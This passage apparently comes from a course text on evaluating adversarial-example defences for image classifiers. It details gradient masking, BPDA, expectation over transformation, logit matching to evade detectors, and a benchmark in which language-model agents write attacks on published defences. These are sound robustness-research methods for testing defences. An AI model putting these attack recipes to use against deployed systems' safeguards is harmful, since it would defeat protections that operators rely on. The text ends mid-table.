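More steps and more random starts help an attack only if the gradients it follows are useful. Gradient masking makes them useless. A model with many adversarial examples can then score as well as a robust one, so the evaluator needs other evidence to tell the two apart.

Masking is common even in peer-reviewed work. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed white-box robustness without a proof, but seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the original papers' threat models.

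### How a model hides its gradients

A network can learn to mask its gradients, as happened with the FGSM-trained networks that had 0.00% accuracy under PGD. Athalye and colleagues focus on defences whose design causes the masking, and they distinguish shattered gradients, stochastic gradients, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because part of the model is not differentiable or causes rounding errors. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.25. Pixels of 0.60 and 0.61 both become 0.50, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves the pixel, even though raising it from 0.60 to 0.63 would make it round to 0.75 and change the network's input by 0.25. JPEG compression causes the same problem, and so does reducing the number of grey levels, the defence in the Minot State project. The cross-entropy gradient that disappears when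 logits are very large is also a shattered gradient.

Stochastic gradients come from random choices at test time. One ImageNet defence resizes each image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 black frame, which allows 12,528 combinations. A gradient computed for one combination shows how to fool the network in that combination, but the next run will probably use another. The designers' strongest attack used a small fixed set of combinations, and the network still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over new random combinations at each step and reduced that figure to 0.0%.

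Vanishing or exploding gradients typically occur when a defence feeds its output back into itself many times. If each of 150 repetitions halves the gradient, together they multiply it by 2⁻¹⁵⁰, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers that most networks use, so the computer rounds it to zero. If each repetition doubles the gradient, the result is too large to store. PixelDefend, the image-cleaning defence that Uesato and colleagues broke, has this problem. Its designers dismissed the idea of attacking the whole system partly because of it, but Athalye and colleagues used approximate gradients and reduced the defence's accuracy to 9%.

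### Warning signs

Some results are impossible or very unlikely if the attack is working properly. Most of the checks in this table come from Athalye et al. and Carlini et al.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with many steps leaves higher accuracy than FGSM | The search is stuck, the steps are too large, or the code has a bug | Plot the loss at every step for a few images, then try smaller steps |
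| A larger budget does not lower accuracy | The attack can't use the extra room | Scale the steps with ε, and reuse successes from smaller budgets |
| Accuracy stays above chance at a very large budget | Gradients are zero or wrong | Classify a solid grey image, then run the attack with no limit |
| A gradient-free attack breaks images that PGD missed | Masked gradients | Look for what those images have in common |
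| A transfer attack breaks images that PGD missed | A defence component is masking the gradients | Remove the components one at a time and attack again |
| Random search breaks images that PGD missed | The gradient attack is badly broken | Check the gradients for zeros and errors |
| Accuracy is higher under attack than on clean images | The attack has the wrong labels, or the model behaves differently during the attack | Check the labels, and confirm that ε = 0 gives clean accuracy |

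PGD and FGSM work in the same permitted region, so PGD can reach every image that FGSM can. A full PGD search should therefore do at least as well as FGSM.

Large budgets are useful because the evaluator knows the answer in advance. At ℓ∞ ε = 1, with pixels from 0 to 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so true robust accuracy is 0% unless the model gives every image the same label. Carlini and colleagues note that the median ℓ2 distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, so a project that reports a median smallest change above 9 has made a mistake.

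A transfer attack makes adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another, so it does not use the defended model's gradients. Thermometer encoding, one of the ICLR defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another model. An attacker with full knowledge of the model could also have used the transferred examples, so the 80% figure was too high. A better attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training without the encoding. They attribute the lower accuracy to training against a weak attack.

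Carlini and colleagues suggest using a source model as similar as possible to the target, often the same network without its defence. They also suggest trying an adversarially trained source model, or several source models at once. The adversarial examples should fool the source model with high confidence, because such examples transfer better.

Researchers who break defences also rely on these signs. Athalye and colleagues reported 0% accuracy for stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off neurons. Two years later, Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explained in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that the attackers had tested a weakened version, which left out the averaging over several runs of the network and doubled a setting to restore clean accuracy. Against the correct version, the original attack reached the target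 label on less than 50% of images even after more than 10,000 steps, whereas examples transferred from the undefended network succeeded on 70%. Dhillon and Carlini took this as a sign of masking, computed gradients without the random pruning, and reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

Random search takes more computation but is easy to program. Carlini and colleagues recommend starting with random points far from the original image and restricting the search to smaller distances each time one fools the model. Testing 100 images with 200,000 samples each takes 20 million passes through the network, which is feasible for a small MNIST model. Because random noise is a weak attack in high dimensions, even a few successes on images where PGD failed are strong evidence that the PGD run was faulty.

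The absence of warning signs is weaker evidence than their presence. For example, existing gradient-free attacks do poorly on randomised models, so a randomised defence can stop both them and PGD even if the model isn't robust.

### The Sabre case

The paper proposing Sabre, a defence that processes inputs before classification, appeared at IEEE S&P 2024, a top computer-security conference. It reported high accuracy under attack, including 92.66% at ε = 0.5. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, wrote that some of the paper's claims were mathematically impossible and that its figures contained evidence that the evaluation was faulty.

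A reader could have found three of the signs without opening the code. Accuracy was higher under 100-step PGD than under FGSM. In some results it was also higher under attack than without one. The 92.66% accuracy is far above the 10% limit that the solid-grey attack sets at this budget for ten classes. This limit also applies to a random defence, because the probabilities it assigns to the ten labels for a single grey image add up to 1.

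In a longer account, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini traced the masking to one line of the evaluation code, which wrapped the defence in BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). This technique runs the real defence forwards but replaces part of it with a simpler function when computing gradients. BPDA helps when a component has no usable gradient. Sabre didn't need it, so the wrapper replaced good gradients with bad ones. Correcting that line reduced robust accuracy to 0%. Dhillon and Carlini had warned in their erratum that BPDA often weakens attacks unless the evaluator applies it very carefully.

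After Carlini reported the bug, Sabre's developers added a component that their paper had not described. The new code contained a second bug, and changing one more line brought accuracy below the baseline. The developers changed the defence again after Carlini's paper appeared, and he reduced accuracy to 0% by disabling one line during the attack.

A numerical check can catch wrong gradients of this kind. The evaluator raises one pixel by 0.001, measures how much the loss changes and divides by 0.001. If the loss rises by 0.0004, the slope is about 0.4, and a gradient of −0.1 from the attack code must be wrong. The check works only for smooth, deterministic models. With a rounding defence, the measured slope and the attack code's gradient will usually both be zero, even though a larger change to the pixel would affect the loss.

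### Indicators of attack failure

Checking for these signs by hand is easy to forget. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned several of them into automatic tests that inspect the model's gradients and the path an attack takes. Each of their six indicators points to a specific failure and a remedy:

| Indicator | When it fires | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use a differentiable approximation of the faulty component |
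| Unstable predictions | The loss at 100 random points very close to the image differs from the original loss by at least 10% on average | Average the loss over random draws |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example on the way but returns an image that the model gets right | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps contribute at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or a larger step size |
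| Transfer failure | The altered image fools the substitute model used for the attack but not the defended model | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

To detect incomplete optimisation, Pintor and colleagues track the best loss found so far. Suppose an attack that minimises its loss starts at 5.0, reaches 1.2 after 90 steps and ends at 1.0 after 100. The last ten steps account for 5% of the total improvement (0.2 of 4.0). This triggers the indicator, so the attack should run for longer.

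Silent success is the easiest of the six to overlook, because the fault can be in the library. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, which they describe as the four most used Python attack libraries. Anyone using one of them should check whether their version returns the best image or the last one.

The order of the tests saves computation. The evaluator first checks about ten images for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions, since a full attack is pointless if either is present. The evaluator then runs the full attack and checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If none of these is found and the attack still fails, the evaluator runs it again on about ten images with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

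Pintor and colleagues applied the procedure to defences whose published evaluations were mostly known to be wrong. These are some of the results, on 100 test images each:

| Defence | Accuracy in the repeated original evaluation (%) | Indicators that fired | Accuracy after the remedies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation (training that saturates the outputs) | 95 | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 1 |
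| k-winners-take-all (only the largest values in each layer survive) | 67 | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 9 |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48 | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 0 |
| Deep neural rejection (an extra class for suspicious inputs) | 75 | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 3 |

These drops are far larger than the sampling error from a hundred images, which is up to ten points either way. As controls, Pintor and colleagues attacked an undefended network, which scored 0%, and an adversarially trained one, which scored 48%. No indicator fired on either, so the tests don't flag every model that resists an attack.

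These checks are still needed when an attack sets its step size automatically, as APGD does. Against defensive distillation, APGD left 99% accuracy with cross-entropy and 0% with the DLR loss. Against a defence that detects suspicious inputs, it left 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR. In both cases, the indicator for unconstrained failure flagged the attack that left accuracy high.

The indicators are harder to interpret on stronger models. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on six recent defences, and the attack failed on some images for every defence, even with no limit on how much it could change them. They conclude that the robustness claims for these models are unreliable. The failures do reveal a weakness in the attack, but they may come from flat regions of the loss far from the original image. An attack can get stuck there and still search effectively within a budget of 8/255, so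 the accuracy measured at that budget may still be correct.

If no indicator fires, the evaluator has ruled out only the failures that the indicators can detect. Pintor and colleagues compare this to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't prove that a program has none.

### Planting an adversarial example

The indicators check for symptoms of a failed attack. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead test the attack on a problem with a known solution. They alter the defended model so that each image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example, then check whether the attack finds it. If the attack doesn't, its failure on the original model is poor evidence that the model is robust.

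For an ordinary classifier, the test replaces only the last layer. All the earlier layers, written f\*, stay the same, so any masking in them remains. For each test image, the procedure is:

1. Draw 999 random points inside the permitted region and one at a corner of it, where every pixel has changed by the full ε.
2. Run these points and the clean image through f\* to get their features, the values that the last layer receives.
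3. Train a new two-class last layer g that gives one label to the clean image and the inner points, and the other label to the corner point. Skip the image if g can't separate them perfectly.
4. Attack the new model g(f\*(x)) from the clean image, with the same code and settings as in the original evaluation.
5. Record whether the attack finds any permitted image with the other label.

The corner point is the planted adversarial example. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 0.95.

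The score means little if the planted examples are too easy to find, so the test also includes random search. Zimmermann and colleagues try 200 random points inside the region and 200 at its corners. If random search does about as well as the attack, a high score is not evidence that the attack is good. The evaluator can make the test harder by adding inner points or by moving the decision boundary closer to the planted example, but if the test is too hard, even a good attack will fail. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version, easing it until the attack almost always succeeds, and then comparing the attack with random search.

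Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original evaluations of 13 published defences on 512 CIFAR-10 images each, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of the 11 defences involved, and the researchers broke the other two.

One of the two, by Sarkar and colleagues, scored 0.04, so the attack missed the planted example on 96% of images. The cause was batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's inputs using averages over many images. The evaluation code had not frozen these averages, so the model kept changing during the attack. Freezing them and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 brought the score to 1.0 and cut robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. Students can easily make the same mistake. In PyTorch, the usual fix is to call `model.eval()` before the attack.

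The second defence, by Yang and colleagues, adds a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. An attack on this defence has to fool the classifier without being detected, so Zimmermann and colleagues use two tests. In one, the planted example escapes detection. In the other, they reverse the detector's decision, so the attack has to find an example that the detector would normally flag. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one test but shouldn't pass both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that also targeted the detector scored 0.99 and lowered accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

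Two flawed evaluations passed the planted test. In one, the attack worked correctly but received the model's predicted labels instead of the true ones. On images the model already misclassified, it pushed the prediction away from the wrong label and sometimes corrected it. The planted test can't detect this error because the altered model classifies every clean image correctly, so the predicted and true labels are the same. In the other, random search succeeded on more than 75% of images, so the test was too easy to be informative.

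A pass is necessary for a trustworthy evaluation but not sufficient, because natural adversarial examples may be harder to find than planted ones. A failed test means that the attack is too weak to support a claim of robustness, but it doesn't prove that the defence is weak. Four of the improved attacks also scored below 0.95, yet they broke the defences they targeted.

The test can also miss flaws in the layer it replaces. AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of dummy-class defences because they convert dummy labels back to real ones after the last layer. Replacing that layer with an ordinary two-class one removes the conversion, so AutoAttack would probably pass the test. A fair test would have to give the altered model two real and two dummy outputs and keep the conversion. Zimmermann and colleagues made similar changes for two defences with unusual last layers, and they advise developers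 of new defences to design their own versions of the test.

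## Designing an attack on the defence itself

In the Minot State project, Hummel and colleagues tested their defence, bit-depth reduction, only on images that were not designed to defeat it. They took the PGD images they had made against the undefended network at ε = 0.15, reduced them to 16 grey levels and classified them again. Accuracy rose from 32.47% to 46.56%. Over five random starts, the gain stayed between 14.08 and 14.60 percentage points, so chance variation in the attack doesn't explain it.

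All five runs, however, attacked the undefended network. PGD used the network's weights but did not account for the rounding, so this was a transfer attack from the undefended network to the defended one. An attacker who knows about the rounding can submit the same images or look for better ones, so 46.56% is only an upper bound on the defended network's robust accuracy.

The missing test is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat. Some researchers also use "adaptive" for attacks that only adjust to the model's responses as they run. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, calls the first kind "defense-adaptive" and the second "iterative-adaptive". PGD adjusts at every step, but the Minot State test did not adapt it to the defence.

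### The missing test of bit-depth reduction

Suppose the 16 levels are evenly spaced and every pixel goes to the nearest one. The defence is then

$$g(x)=\frac{\mathrm{round}(15x)}{15}$$

and the defended classifier is f(g(x)). Neighbouring levels are 1/15, or 0.067, apart. As with any rounding defence, the gradient through g is zero, so ordinary PGD stays at its starting point. A student who simply put the rounding inside the model and ran PGD again would probably measure a much higher accuracy than 46.56%, and it would mean even less.

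The backward-pass approximation, BPDA, which the Sabre evaluation applied where it wasn't needed, is the right tool for this zero gradient. With g in the forward pass and a similar smooth function h in the backward pass, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),y\big)\;\approx\;J_h(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

J_h is the matrix of h's derivatives. Rounding moves a pixel by at most 0.033, so g(x) is close to x, and the simplest choice is h(x) = x. J_h is then the identity matrix and drops out of the formula, so the attack uses the network's gradient at the rounded image to update the unrounded one. In PyTorch, one line before the network implements this, `z = x + (g(x) - x).detach()`, and z is then the network's input.

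Athalye and colleagues, who introduced BPDA, stress that the approximation should be used only in the backward pass. When they used it in the forward pass as well, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times weaker against thermometer encoding. They also found that BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD because each gradient is slightly wrong. The same technique works on a layer in the middle of a network if the evaluator can find a smooth function that approximates that layer.

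A full test of the Minot State defence would go like this:

1. Put g inside the model and check that accuracy at ε = 0 equals the defended network's clean accuracy.
2. Run PGD with the BPDA gradient, measuring the budget between the original image and the altered image before rounding.
3. Keep the unrounded image from one step to the next.
4. Judge success with the real rounding in place.
5. Count an image as broken if either the new attack or the old transferred image fools the defended network.
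6. Attack the undefended network again with the same number of steps and restarts.

The third step is easy to get wrong. If the attack brightens a black pixel by 0.01 per update, the first three updates take it to 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, which all round to 0. The fourth takes it to 0.04, which rounds to 0.067, and the network receives a different value for the first time. If the code saved the rounded image after each update, the pixel would go back to 0 every time and never reach 0.04.

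The sixth step keeps the comparison fair. Comparing the 20-step result on the undefended network with a 400-step result on the defended one would mix up the effect of the defence with that of the extra attack steps.

### What either outcome would mean

If the two networks end up with about the same accuracy, the 14-point gain arose because the attack didn't account for the rounding, and the defence adds no measurable robustness at this budget. The defended network could also end up less accurate than the other.

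If accuracy stays near 46%, either the gain is real or the attack failed. To find out which, the evaluator would need to run the checks for masked gradients, above all an attack without gradients and a run at a very large budget. Even if the gain is real, the network would still be wrong on more than half of the digits under attack.

There is some reason to expect a small real gain at ε = 0.15, because rounding changes how far the attacker can move a pixel. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white. For a pure black pixel, the largest change that reaches the network is:

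| ε | Largest change without the defence | Largest change after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.067 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.133 |
| 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.200 |

At a budget of 0.15, rounding reduces the attacker's effective budget on black and white pixels to 0.133. Linear interpolation between the project's PGD results at 0.10 and 0.15 gives the undefended network an accuracy of about 47% at 0.133, almost exactly the accuracy measured with the defence. This estimate is crude because accuracy changes steeply in that range, and the close agreement may be partly luck. But it suggests that the defence did little more than round the perturbation down.

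At a budget of 0.17, the same rounding helps the attacker, so the defended network would probably do worse than the undefended one. The project tested its defence only at 0.15. An adaptive test should therefore cover several budgets, including some just above the points where a black pixel rounds up to the next level (0.033, 0.1 and 0.167).

### Thirteen defences, most of them already tested adaptively

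An adaptive attack is not necessarily a good one. The share of defence papers that used adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Most of the papers proposing these defences had used adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen using only well-known techniques.

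Evaluators often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to fit the new one. An evaluator can apply BPDA or average over random draws, call the result adaptive, and still miss the part of the defence that stops the attack.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general. They say that some of the underlying techniques may still improve robustness. But their evidence against the original evaluations is hard to dispute. They contacted the developers of every defence before submitting the paper, and all but one group, which didn't reply, acknowledged that the attacks worked.

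### From a description to an attack

Designing an attack starts with a description of every step between the image file and the final label, including resizing, added noise, voting and rejection. This description is best written from the source code, because Tramèr and colleagues found that knowing what an implementation does is often more useful than following the theory behind it. One of the thirteen defences they studied, a generative classifier, uses three networks, combines four scores for each class, repeats the calculation for ten random draws and then rejects inputs with unusual class probabilities.

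The next task is to find which component most affects the defence's output. Printing the size of each term, or switching off one component at a time, will often reveal it. In the generative classifier, only one of the four scores strongly influenced the answer. The developers had attacked all four at once and failed even at very large budgets. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the one important score, matched the class scores of clean images to get past the rejection step, and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1% at ε = 8/255.

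Sometimes the part of a defence that stops the attack contributes nothing to the classification. One defence based on error-correcting codes took the exponential of its outputs and then the logarithm. This changes nothing in exact arithmetic, but on a computer it makes the gradients unstable. Its paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at ℓ∞ ε = 0.5, well above the 10% limit that the solid-grey attack sets for ten classes. Removing the unstable operations and aiming the attack at several wrong classes reduced accuracy to 5% at ε = 0.031.

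An evaluator may remove or replace a component of the defence while searching for adversarial images, provided they test the final images on the complete defence. But leaving out preprocessing that the attack could have included is a mistake. One defence compresses images to stop attacks that change only a few pixels. An attack defeated it simply by including the compression in differentiable form, and needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended model.

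The third task is to write a loss that is high only when the attack succeeds, which Tramèr and colleagues call a consistent loss. Cross-entropy doesn't fully meet this condition. Suppose a model gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each. The model is right, and the cross-entropy is 0.92. If another permitted image gives the true class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55, the model is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. An attack that maximised cross-entropy perfectly would therefore return the first image, which doesn't fool the model. The highest wrong logit minus the true logit is negative for the first image and positive for the second, so this loss ranks them correctly.

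When a defence uses an unusual training loss, the attack may need a different loss too. One of the thirteen defences trained the network to map images of each class close to that class's target vector, then classified each image by the nearest vector. An attack that optimised the distance to those vectors directly, instead of a cross-entropy computed from them, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to under 0.5%.

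The evaluator then optimises the loss function, starting with plain gradient steps and adding complexity only when they fail. In every case, the successful attack was simpler than the one in the original paper. A simple attack is also easier to fix. If the loss rises but the label doesn't change, the loss function is probably wrong. If the loss doesn't rise, the gradient or the step size is a more likely cause, and an attack that uses only the model's scores or labels may work better.

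Each failed attempt suggests a new explanation to test, so the evaluator repeats the process, which has no natural end point. Athalye and colleagues note that a defender must rule out every way past the defence, because an attacker needs only one. Projects should record their failed attempts, since a reader can judge an unbroken defence only by the attacks it faced.

### Averaging over randomness

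The averaging that defeated the random-resizing defence is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. Its general form is

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big]\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\big(f_{r_i}(x),y\big)$$

Here r stands for the random choices, f_r is the network with those choices fixed, and r₁ to r_n are independent samples of r, redrawn at every step. If the defence also contains a component without a usable gradient, each term in the sum can be a BPDA gradient.

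Averaging matters because PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. Suppose the average gradient for a pixel is 0.2, and individual draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw then has the wrong sign 42% of the time. The average of 25 draws has the wrong sign 16% of the time, and the average of 100 draws has the wrong sign 2% of the time. An evaluator can find a suitable n by doubling it until accuracy stops falling, as with the number of steps.

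Counting an image as broken if a randomised model gets it wrong at any step can produce false successes. If the model errs on 1% of random draws for an image, it will almost certainly err at least once in 1,000 steps, even if the attack does nothing. The code should save the most promising image and then classify it again with fresh draws.

Tramèr and colleagues found a related effect with the generative classifier. A few thousand random perturbations per image reduced its MNIST accuracy below 50% because the model's estimates of its scores varied a lot from one run to the next. This drop could be mistaken for weak resistance to noise.

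Some defences run an optimisation to replace the input with a cleaner one, such as the closest image that a generative model can produce. Gradients through that optimisation tend to vanish or explode, so the attack needs a different remedy. Athalye and colleagues write the attack image as h(z), where h is a function whose outputs the defence g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attack can then search over z using ordinary gradients of f(h(z)), where f is the classifier, while keeping the image h(z) within the budget.

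### k-Winners-Take-All

A defence can be deterministic and still behave almost randomly under small changes to its input. An ordinary layer passes on all its positive values, but k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image can alter which values it keeps, making the output jump. k-WTA's designers wanted these jumps because they make the gradient useless to an attacker.

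They reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, using a ResNet-18 that kept a tenth of the values in each layer. Accuracy under attack was 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training.

Tramèr and colleagues found several weaknesses in this evaluation before running anything. The attacks took only 20 to 40 steps, with no restarts, and the developers didn't plot accuracy against ε. The developers had tried transfer attacks from an independently trained copy of the network, which they called the strongest black-box attack, but no attack that queried the defended model for its scores or labels. Tramèr and colleagues say that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks can't refute a claim of about 50% accuracy or lower.

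They first tried PGD with 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the margin between the true class and its nearest rival along a random direction, for changes of at most 0.1% of the input range. The margin stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new value, and stayed constant again. A gradient describes the slope of one plateau and contains no information about the next jump.

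This suggested measuring the slope over a wider region. For each step, they drew 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255 and used them to estimate an average gradient. The two versions of the paper describe the calculation differently. The longer one prints a formula that averages gradients at the perturbed images, whereas the conference version by Tramèr and colleagues describes finite differences, which need only the loss. A standard finite-difference estimate is

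$$\hat g(x)=\frac{1}{2n\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(f(x+\delta_i),y\big)-L\big(f(x-\delta_i),y\big)\Big]\,\delta_i$$

where each δᵢ is a random perturbation with standard deviation σ. If the loss is higher at x + δᵢ than at x − δᵢ, the estimate moves towards δᵢ, and otherwise away from it. The jumps largely cancel over thousands of pairs, leaving the overall trend.

After 100 steps with this estimate, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The attack uses 20,000 perturbations at each of the 100 steps, or two million evaluations per image. A student could still run it on a hundred images, which is enough to distinguish 50% from 0.16%.

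The 0.16% is far below what adversarial training achieves without k-WTA. As with thermometer encoding, the attack used during training was too weak, because the jumps blocked both it and the evaluator's attack. Tramèr and colleagues saw this in several of the thirteen defences, so a project that combines a new defence with adversarial training should always test adversarial training alone as a baseline.

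### When a detector can reject the input

Some defences add a detector that refuses suspicious inputs. The attacker then has to cause a wrong label and also keep the detector quiet. If m(x′) is the margin of the strongest wrong class over the true one, d(x′) is the detector's suspicion score, and the detector rejects anything above a threshold τ, one suitable objective is

$$\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\ \min\big\{\,m(x'),\ \tau-d(x')\,\big\}$$

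The minimum is positive only when the image is both misclassified and accepted. The sum of the two quantities can be positive even when the detector rejects the image. For example, an image with a margin of 5 and a suspicion score 2 above the threshold has a sum of 3, which looks like a success. The minimum is −2, so the attack goes on to reduce the suspicion score. If the two quantities have very different scales, the evaluator can divide each by a positive constant without changing when the minimum is positive.

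A detector by Roth and colleagues, published in 2019, shows why ordinary attacks can make detection look easy. It measures how far the predicted class leads each other class in the logits, adds random noise to the image, and measures the lead again. A large loss of lead triggers a rejection. These invented numbers illustrate what it detects:

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Lead lost |
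|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Altered by PGD | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| Altered by Carlini–Wagner | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |
| Altered to resemble a clean image | 6 | 5 | 1 |

PGD maximises the loss, which produces images with abnormally high confidence. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change and stops just past the decision boundary, where a little noise is enough to push the image back across it. With a threshold of 3, the detector would catch both kinds of image. The developers had also combined PGD with EOT, but this attack still produced overconfident images and rarely evaded the detector.

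Tramèr and colleagues aimed for images that looked normal to the detector. They picked a clean image xₜ from another class and searched for a permitted x′ with the same logits, by minimising

$$\big\|z(x')-z(x_t)\big\|_2^2$$

where z(x) is the list of logits for x. The developers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255. Logit matching fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When the attack also averaged the matching objective over noise, detection fell to 0%, so the detector flagged attacked images less often than clean ones.

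EOT therefore helped only after the objective had changed. Logit matching also worked against several other defences, which makes it a good attack to try early on any detector that uses a network's outputs. It will probably work less well if the underlying classifier is adversarially trained, since small changes to the input can't easily make such a model produce another class's logits. Tramèr and colleagues left that combination as an open question.

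A rejected adversarial image is scored as a success for the defence. A detector that rejects everything would get a perfect score, so the evaluator has to fix τ before scoring and report how many clean images the detector rejects at that value.

### Whether the work can be automated

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. This is good evidence against using a fixed attack such as AutoAttack as a final test, but weaker evidence against using a program that can read the defence's code and write a new attack for it.

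*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for that kind of program. Language-model agents that can read files and write and run code receive a defence's source code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. They have to return altered versions of the images. The benchmark has 51 implementations of real defences, taken from 46 papers, and 24 exercises from Google's 2020 *Self-study course in evaluating adversarial robustness*, in which learners break published defences rewritten in short, clear code. An agent breaks a defence if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

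In the first version, from March 2025, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. (The counts for the real defences are inconsistent, with 6 of 51 in the text and 9 of 51 in a figure caption.) The version published that July added newer runs, in which Carlini and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 and combined several agents:

| Agent | Course exercises broken (%) | Real defences broken (%) |
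|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87 | 37 |

Success on the exercises is a poor predictor of success on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 scored similarly on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice the share of real defences.

Many failures had little to do with designing attacks. The March agent worked in four stages: run the model, make it differentiable, try FGSM, then try PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. FGSM worked on 13 and PGD on 11. None of the tested models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

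The remaining failures fit the argument of Tramèr and colleagues better. In one case, a component had no gradient, so the agent made one up from the sum of the input pixels. The code ran, but the resulting direction was useless. When PGD failed because of masked gradients, the agent never found a remedy. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* contains the early agents' logs, which show where they got stuck. The newest model included is Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

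A score of 100% may also be impossible. The benchmark includes some defences that use adversarial training, and a sound adversarially trained model can keep more than half of its clean accuracy under every known attack. Some of the unbroken defences may therefore work, at least in part.

"Cannot be automated" was too strong, because by mid-2025 agents could break more than a third of these real defences without a person designing each attack. The newest models in the table are more than a year old, so current agents can probably do better, although the table doesn't show by how much. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents discovered white-box attacks on language models that were stronger than more than 30 existing methods, and calls this a step towards fully automated adaptive testing.

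A student project can use an agent as a cheap extra attacker. In the March experiments, a run cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. A successful attack counts against the defence no matter who wrote it, but an agent that fails may only have been unable to get the code to run. The evaluator therefore needs to read the agent's logs before treating a failure as evidence of robustness. This requires knowing what a good attack looks like, and a practical way to learn is to break a few of the 24 course exercises by hand.

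## Testing other kinds of change to the input

An adaptive attack can test a defence thoroughly, but only against the changes that the threat model permits. A digit classifier that withstands every pixel change of up to 0.3 may still misclassify a digit rotated by 20 degrees. A project that claims general robustness therefore needs evidence from several kinds of change.

### How the norm regions overlap

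If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ budget, the change has an ℓ2 length of

$$\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74$$

This is more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. If the attacker instead changes a single value by 0.5, the change just fits the ℓ2 budget but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget. Neither region contains the other, and the same is true of an ℓ1 budget of 12, which some recent papers use:

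| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | ℓ1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
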